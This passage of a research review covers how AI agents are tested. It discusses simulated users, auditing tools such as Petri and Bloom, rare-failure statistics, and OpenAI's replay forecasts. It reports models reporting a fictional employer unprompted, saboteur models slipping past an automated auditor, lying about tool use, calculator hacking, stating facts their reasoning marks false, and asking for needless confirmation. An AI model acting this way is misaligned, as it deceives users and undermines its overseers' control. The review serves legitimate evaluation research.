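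Giving simulated users profiles lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues present this as a more realistic stress test, but some of the extra failures came from the simulator not following its instructions. In one task, the customer must insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking. A simulator with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at the first attempt. The agent then failed because the simulated customer had changed the task, much as it would fail if a perturbation made the task unsolvable. The effect of profiles ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5, both with the same simulator model but in different domains.

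### Measuring the distance from real users

Matching simulated users to real ones one by one can miss a different problem. If every simulated customer is plausible but they all behave alike, the test still leaves out most of the variety in real use. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compare whole populations. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, and a clustering program sorts the descriptions into 500 types. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in type c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

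JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / M(c))

The distance is 0 when the two populations have the same mix of behaviours. Between real users and other real users with similar goals, it was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of 24 simulators on coding, was at 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. It rarely produced the terse, authoritative messages that real users write, and it added greetings and thanks that they leave out. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each play some of the users reduced the coding distance slightly, to 0.226. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes a similar comparison along eight dimensions, including emotion and error.

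A simulator can do well on one measure of realism and badly on another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, scored 0.247 on Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations, nearly matching Gemini 3.1 Pro. But as a τ-bench customer, it had the lowest User-Sim Index of all 31 simulators, 46.9. A model may resemble people asking for help with code but be unable to play an airline passenger with a complicated request.

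Google's ConvApparel project tests whether a simulator reacts believably to an unfamiliar agent. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 shopping conversations in which 897 people talked to either a helpful agent or a deliberately confusing one. They built three simulators: one used only a prompt, one also retrieved similar human conversations as examples, and one was fine-tuned on human conversations. The last two showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations with the confusing agent than with the helpful one, even though their data came only from conversations with the helpful one. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in Google's announcement of the project, describe the prompt-only simulator as unnaturally polite and patient with the confusing agent.

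This ability matters for testing because a developer usually wants to know how people will react to an agent that doesn't exist yet. However, all three simulators were easy to tell apart from real users. A trained classifier separated human from simulated conversations with 99% accuracy, and a much simpler one that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%.

Simulators also differ from people in the individual steps they take. In a 2025 study that Seshadri and colleagues cite, Lu and colleagues compared the steps of simulated shoppers with those in real online shopping sessions and found large differences. A simulator that gets individual steps wrong could still match the overall mix of behaviour, but it can't reproduce what a particular shopper would have done.

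### Does greater likeness improve forecasts?

Zhou and colleagues' published scores for 31 simulators can be used to check roughly whether the more human-like ones are also better calibrated. The rank correlation between each simulator's average on the four behavioural scores and the accuracy of its calibration is only about 0.13, where 1 would mean that the most human-like simulators were always the best calibrated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error, 8.1 points, which is as low as the error between groups of people, but its behaviour was among the three least human-like. The calibration errors are noisy because each group of people attempted each task only once, and this noise could hide a modest relationship.

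Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested this more directly. They took 483 human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent's success rate was 61%, and had several simulators attempt the same tasks with the same agent. One simulator used RealUserSim's profiles, and another used their own method, CUE, which learns a numerical summary of a user's behaviour and turns it into written commands. The figures below are the differences, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with each simulator. As in a real forecast, the profiles came from a general pool rather than from the participants themselves.

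| Model playing the customer | No profile | RealUserSim profile | CUE profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

Profiles made the forecast clearly better in two of six cases and clearly worse in three. Both methods generally made the simulators more human-like, but a profile can also make a simulator lose track of the customer's goal. In some of the worse cases, the simulated customer caused far too many of the failures. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and RealUserSim profiles, the share of failures due to the customer differed from the human share by 63 percentage points, compared with 12 without a profile.

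With GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, CUE reproduced the kinds of mistake the agent made in the human conversations more closely than a simulator without a profile did. But in that test CUE was given the completed human conversation before replaying the task, so the result doesn't show that it can predict an agent's mistakes in advance.

Some evidence from other uses is more favourable. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that no change of prompt made the two groups hard to tell apart. Changing the model's weights closed the gap and removed a bias in evaluating search systems. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reported that assistants trained with more realistic simulators did better on requests from real conversations. This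 benefit in training doesn't show that the simulators can predict where an agent will fail.

Developers often need to know only which of two agents is better. A simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score would still rank the agents correctly. The τ-bench comparisons with people can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each used a single agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking holds.

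## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A company that fears its agent might refund the wrong customer can ask whether this can happen and how often it will. A single recorded case is enough to show that it can, but the frequency depends on how common the triggering situations are in real use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates rare-event exploration, which studies what rare outputs look like, from rare-event estimation, which measures their probability.

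A test designed to find rare failures is usually bad at estimating how often they occur, and vice versa. To find failures, a tester picks inputs that are likely to cause them, much as AgentNoiseBench's creators tuned their noise against a strong model. If 40 of 100 such inputs cause a failure, the 40% mostly reflects how well the tester searched. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones because the tester looked in the wrong place.

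### How automated search works

Most automated searches run in a loop. A program proposes a scenario, runs the agent on it and scores how close the result came to the failure. It then bases its next proposals on the highest-scoring scenarios. A graded score matters because plain pass-or-fail results don't show which scenarios to build on. If 1,000 scenarios all pass, the tester can't tell which of them nearly failed.

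Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to run tests and score the results. The tester writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to explore in ordinary language. An auditor model then plans the scenario, writes the target model's system prompt, plays the user, and makes up the tools and their results. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

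Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, lists more than 170 seeds, a default limit of 30 turns, and 38 scoring dimensions, such as sycophancy. An optional filter screens the auditor's messages for realism.

In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seeds, some models reported apparent wrongdoing at a fictional employer without being asked to. Anthropic then changed one element of the scenario at a time. Models reported wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and usually less often when the company's leaders weren't complicit. Some tried to report conduct that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The search found some of the causes of this behaviour, but it can't be used to estimate how often an agent that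 summarises a company's documents would do the same.

Rollback alone would inflate such an estimate. If the target misbehaves in 5% of attempts and the auditor tries ten independent continuations, the chance of at least one bad transcript is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that there are none. In an exercise with three models set up as saboteurs, Anthropic's automated auditing agent exposed only one. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts.

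A companion tool, Bloom, aims at measurement. In Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, the tester names one behaviour, and language models generate many scenarios around it, act them out without rollback and score the results from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to models with a planted quirk than to ordinary ones for nine of ten quirks. (On the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model was just as bad.)

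Still, an elicitation rate doesn't measure how often a failure occurs in production (its prevalence), because the scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour and each conversation continues until the auditor succeeds or runs out of turns. The rate also depends on which model plays the auditor. With GPT-5 as the auditor, one model with a planted quirk scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points higher with other auditors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know the true prevalence. Bloom is therefore better suited to comparing models under the same settings than to forecasting incidents.

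### Choosing which tests to run

The same conflict appears when a developer can run only part of a benchmark. In *Evaluating More with Less* (November 2026), Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues compared fourteen ways of choosing tasks before running the agent, plus one method that uses other agents' past results. They applied these methods to published results from ten agent benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents each. For each selection, they counted the failures it contained and measured how closely its success rate matched the full benchmark's.

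These are the median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified when each method chose 100 of the 500 tasks:

| Method | Failures found | Error in success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| Category Partition | 29.0 | 1.8 points | $47 |
| Language model picks the hardest tasks | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |

Running all 500 tasks costs about $225. Category Partition groups tasks by features such as software project and description length, then takes one task from each group in turn. In the third method, a language model rates each task on five kinds of difficulty and selects those with the highest total. This method finds nearly twice as many failures as random choice, but its 53% failure rate is a poor estimate of an agent's overall rate, because the typical agent fails only 27% of the full benchmark. The selected tasks also cost more to run because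 agents take longer on hard tasks.

Across the ten benchmarks, all six difficulty-based methods found significantly more failures than random choice but estimated the success rate significantly less accurately.

Category Partition's advantage is less certain. It had the lowest error on five benchmarks, but on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, its error was 13.8 points, against 4.2 for random choice. One likely reason is that it takes tasks equally from small and large groups without correcting for their size. It splits SWE-bench Verified into 89 groups, so a selection of 100 tasks includes at most two from each. The five largest groups contain 35% of the benchmark but can supply only ten of the 100 tasks. Category Partition also chooses the same tasks for every agent, so one lucky selection can make its error look low for all of them.

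Even a perfect selection of tasks only reproduces the benchmark score, so it misses whatever the benchmark misses. It also doesn't determine how many times to run each task. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to use early results and similarities between prompts to choose which prompts to run more times when the first few attempts have shown no failure.

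### What a clean test record proves

If every trial has the same probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. An agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day could still fail in up to about 300 of them.

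This bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble production, and if the grader recognises the failure when it occurs. Running 100 tasks ten times each produces 1,000 results, but if the failure depends on the task, the repeats add little information and the bound is closer to 3/100 than to 3/1,000.

Plain sampling is impractical for very rare failures. A failure that occurs on average once in ten million trials has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. A tester would need about 30 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Measuring its rate to within about 10% requires roughly 100 failures, which would take about a billion trials.

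Testers can estimate the probability of a rare failure with fewer samples by breaking it into a chain of less rare steps. Suppose that one run in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for five levels. The probability of reaching the last level is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Testers can estimate each step separately with 20,000 samples, continuing only from runs that reached the previous level. *SCARCE* (2026) puts the total at about 100,000 samples, where plain sampling would need about ten million for a good estimate. The method requires a score that shows how close an unfinished run is to failure. People often can't write such a score by hand, so *SCARCE* uses embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the model's internal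 activity to decide which half-written responses should get more samples.

### Testing risky cases more often and correcting for it

A tester can also test risky situations more often than they occur and then correct for it. Suppose that refunds to cancelled cards make up 1% of requests. The tester spends 500 of 1,000 tests on them and sees 25 failures, or 5%. The other 500 tests cover ordinary requests and produce one failure, or 0.2%. The raw failure rate is 26/1,000, or 2.6%. Weighting each group by its share of use gives

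0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.25%

The raw rate is more than ten times too high. This method, stratified sampling, is the production failure rate formula with measured rates in it, so it also needs the right shares. If the risky group's true share isn't 1%, the same test results imply a different rate:

| Risky group's share of use | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.44% |
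| 10% | 0.68% |

Only data from production can show which share is right.

The example's second weakness is that ordinary requests account for about 80% of the estimated failures, but that part of the estimate is based on a single failed test. With one failure in 500, the true rate for ordinary requests could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%. Testing the risky group heavily uncovered far more failures than random sampling would have, but it made the overall estimate less precise. If the measured rates are right, the standard error of the overall estimate is about 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for a thousand requests drawn at random from production.

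Testing a risky group heavily does improve the estimate when that group causes most of the failures. If ordinary requests failed only once in 100,000, the same split of 500 and 500 would give an estimate with about a quarter of the standard error of random sampling.

Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to individual inputs. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution Q, which favours failures, instead of from the real distribution P. Each failure then counts with weight P(x)/Q(x):

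estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all failed tests

In the refund example, each risky failure has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the ordinary one has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, or 99 times as much. The weights sum to 25 × 0.02 + 1.98 = 2.48, and dividing by 1,000 again gives about 0.25%.

Researchers used rare-failure methods on self-driving cars and image classifiers before applying them to language models, and Jones and colleagues cite examples from 2018 and 2019. For language models, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) starts with a rough proposal Q, runs some tests, shifts Q towards the inputs that failed, and repeats. The result is unbiased only if Q can produce every input on which the model might fail, so the method mixes some of P into Q. If a tenth of the tests come from P, no failure can have a weight above 10.

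Without that safeguard, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a kind of request makes up 10% of use, but the proposal produces it only once in 10,000 tests. A tester who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and the estimate then leaves out a tenth of all use without any warning. If one such request appears and the agent fails, that failure has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimated failure rate above 100%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It can happen even when the proposal produces many failures, if most of them are of another kind.

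### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Rare failures can come from the model's randomness as well as from unusual inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on the same 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

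To avoid drawing 10,000 samples each time, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers. They calculate the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. They judge each answer and calculate its probability under the original and altered models. If the altered model was 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure.

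If the altered model differs too much from the original, it produces failures the original would almost never produce, and the weights become erratic. The researchers therefore tune how strongly they alter the model, and they can have the altered model write only the opening and the original write the rest. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and produced matching estimates. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

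They also used the method to compare rewordings of requests. In one case, rewording raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, though the second figure is the highest among 25 rewordings. Brute-force sampling can't confirm a value as small as 5 in a trillion, and the estimate may be that low only because the altered model missed the original's usual route to a harmful answer. Other rewordings changed estimates by several orders of magnitude at probabilities high enough for sampling to check, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the same request in other words.

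The method needs access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length first. Agents are harder to test this way because the weights multiply across steps. If the altered model is twice as likely as the original to take each of 20 steps, the weight of the whole run is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and small differences between runs become very large differences in weight. A test with several turns would also need a simulated user, which would introduce errors of its own.

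### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure and extrapolate to a much larger number of queries. Their basic measure is the elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers a given query. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but measuring p still lets us distinguish it from a less risky query that fails once in a billion.

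The more queries a model receives, the higher the largest p among them is likely to be. Let Q(n) be the value of p that one query in n exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, a tester can estimate Q(100) and, roughly, Q(1,000), but needs Q(100,000) to know how large p is likely to get in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests how to get there. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. For many distributions, the share of queries S(ψ) that score above a high value ψ falls roughly exponentially:

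log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by a constant. Suppose Q(100) is 1 in a million and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 6 to 4, so the constant is two thirds. The next tenfold increase brings −log Q to 2.67, which makes Q(10,000) about 1 in 460. Another brings it to 1.78, which makes Q(100,000) about 1 in 60.

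The forecast also gives the chance that at least one of n queries leads to a failure, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i does. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to lead to a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

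To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that Claude models would reply with a particular harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives this exactly. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close.

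On average, the forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by over three orders of magnitude on average. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method.

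Defining failure as a single target sentence is also narrow, because a model can give the same dangerous information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many full replies and checked them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted when the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time. They also forecast the highest probability that any of up to 90,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on the probability scale. Forecasts of how often a system prompt would make such an answer more likely than not were off by about one order of magnitude on average. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

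Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst case in the remaining 70% well. This was an easier test because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, both sets contained versions of the same 309 requests, which would also make prediction easier.

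### When the extrapolation fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) distinguish two assumptions behind the forecast. The scores must continue along the straight line well beyond the test set, and the test set must include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. Their example is a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A million test prompts would probably include none, while ten billion prompts in production would include about 100. The line would then describe only the common prompts, and fitting it more carefully would not reveal the rare type.

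They tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and scored the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

Jones and colleagues found underestimates in only about a third of their forecasts. The difference probably comes from the queries. For each substance, they generated all the queries by giving the same model the same instructions, so a small sample was likely to resemble the rest. Real prompts come from many people with different purposes, so a small sample can easily miss a whole type of prompt. Jones and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt to the model, or changes in the type of query between testing and use.

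Schwarzer and Niekum propose to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, make the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to lower the risk cut the same error by a factor of less than 6. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial.

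A forecast can also become accurate because the model gets worse. In an early version without safeguards, the forecast error fell while the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore applies only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score. Since that score depends only on the first word of a reply, a model could still learn to leak the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

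## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new model's failures

To turn test results into a production failure rate, a tester has to know how common each situation is in real use. A company that already runs a chatbot has this information in its logs. A random sample of past conversations contains misspellings, half-remembered details and odd requests about as often as they occur in real use, so testers don't have to invent them or guess how common they are. In June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a forecasting method based on such samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call it deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

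### From old conversation to forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Software has already removed account identifiers and other identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation after the chosen message. The part that remains is called the prefix.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, then have a grader model check each reply for every tracked kind.
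5. Freeze the share of replies that show each kind. These shares are the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user has asked a chatbot to compare three laptops and then writes, "ok which has the better battery??" The replay keeps the comparison and the question but deletes the old model's answer, and the new model writes its own. If the new model claims to have checked reviews that it never opened, the grader records one case of lying about tools. If the grader finds 20 such cases in 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

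Replaying a single reply requires no simulated user, because a real person wrote the message the model answers. But it can't show what that person would have written next, or reveal a failure that builds up over several exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each forecast requires conversations with an earlier model, so these four releases allow three sets of forecasts. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hateful text, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as claiming that unfinished work is complete. The sample excludes business accounts,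 OpenAI's coding agent Codex and all conversations with attached files, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
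| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common.

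For a release decision, the simplest question is whether a failure will become more or less frequent. OpenAI usually tests this with Challenging Prompts, a set of past user prompts selected because they had caused misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts on disallowed content. In the 13 cases where a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times.

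These 13 cases pool all three sets of forecasts, and the researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the outcomes were known. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation got 4 of 4 right and the Challenging Prompts got 2 of 4. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model produced any in response to the prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the prompts got 7 of 10. Where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, both methods did little better than chance, with 8 and 9 correct out of 14.

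Before release, moreover, a developer doesn't know which rates will change. Compared with GPT-5.2's production rates, the GPT-5.4 forecasts implied a change of at least 1.5 times for eight of the 20 failures. In three of those eight, the rate then moved the other way. (Williams and colleagues instead derive the direction by comparing two simulated rates, which cancels some of the simulation's constant errors.)

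### Against the assumption that nothing changes

A developer could also forecast without a simulation, by assuming that each failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model. Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than this assumption.

Some of the published figures don't show whether the simulation forecasts better than assuming no change. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. But some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly preserves their order will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5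 for both.

The researchers had registered a formal test in advance. If a failure occurs K times in N conversations and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the outcome was less surprising under that forecast. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). This doesn't show that the simulation is worse, because leaving out one failure, fabricated facts, would give it the better average. Leaving out lying about tools instead would put it further behind. The score also gives more weight to common failures, so missing the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 worsened the simulation's average more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

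The simulation came closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change did for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues emphasize the first result because large changes matter most for a release. However, assuming no change is bound to do badly on failures whose rates changed a lot.

The simulation forecast failures better than the Challenging Prompts did, coming closer to the actual rate for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The Challenging Prompts cause failures far more often than ordinary use does, so the researchers had to convert their results into production rates. For each kind of failure, they fitted a straight line to results from three earlier models, and three points barely constrain a line. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, from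 which the researchers forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4.

The timing also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but these did not significantly beat either alternative. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered the published forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. They later found and fixed an error that had made the Challenging Prompts look worse. They disclose all this and say that the corrected result no longer counts as confirmation.

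Many of the errors also made GPT-5.4 look safer than it was. Of its eleven forecasts for disallowed content, eight were too low.

### The 21-fold error and its causes

Calculator hacking means using the web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. About 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 were available for replay, which would have produced about 70 cases at the actual rate. The forecast corresponds to about three, so bad luck in a small sample doesn't explain the gap.

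A forecast can go wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the replay software doesn't behave like the live product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after the release. Write r(A → B) for the failure rate when model A answers prefixes from conversations with model B, and r(A) for A's real production rate. Then:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

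The left side is the forecast divided by the actual rate. On the right, the first bracket compares two replays that use the same model and software, so any difference between them comes from changed user inputs. The second bracket compares a replay with the real rate for the same model and traffic, so any difference comes from the replay environment.

The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. A developer can look for such problems before a release by replaying the current model on its own traffic, where the right answer is already known.

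Changed inputs mattered less in this study, but the GPT-5 releases followed one another closely and served similar purposes. If a new model can book travel, people will ask it to, and old conversations will contain few such requests. Failure rates also changed while the model stayed the same. The typical failure's rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than a sample spread over months.

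Replay can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. A new behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations they sampled, with a less than 1% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit therefore rules out new failures that common if it detects anything that appears at least ten times, an assumption supported by only one known case.

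Testers can't measure much rarer failures unless they sample risky cases more often and correct for the oversampling. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) presents deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Replaying an agent's work

A chat reply depends mainly on the text of the conversation. An agent's next step also depends on the state of files, databases and websites at that moment, and one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Much of that state will have changed by the time of a replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

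Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the tool results. They gave this simulator four aids:

- the original run, so that a repeated call can return its original result, including a temporary failure
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can execute commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

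They tried this on about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' own use of Codex. GPT-5.4 was the original agent, and GPT-5.5 took over partway through each run. A judge, also GPT-5.4, saw the shared opening and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. With the aids, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them and close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

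A simulation can pass this test and still give a useless forecast. Suppose a tool crashes in 2% of real runs, and the agent misbehaves in half of those runs and in no others. Its true failure rate is 1%. If simulated tools never crash, the forecast is zero. But only 2% of the judge's pairs would contain a clue, so even a perfect judge would mistake the simulated run for the real one 49% of the time. A simulator that guesses a file's contents can also introduce a silent fault that the real tool never had. The judge and the simulator were also the same model, so the judge may have overlooked errors that the simulator tends to make.

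A comparison of failure rates is better evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars". But this is the easiest case, because a model replaying its own work tends to make similar tool calls, so the simulator can copy the recorded results. When a new model makes different calls, the simulator has fewer recorded results to copy. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they published no comparison with its behaviour after release.

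### Replaying public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, but an outside auditor could use WildChat, the public collection from which RealUserSim took its profiles. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would show less of a given failure 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

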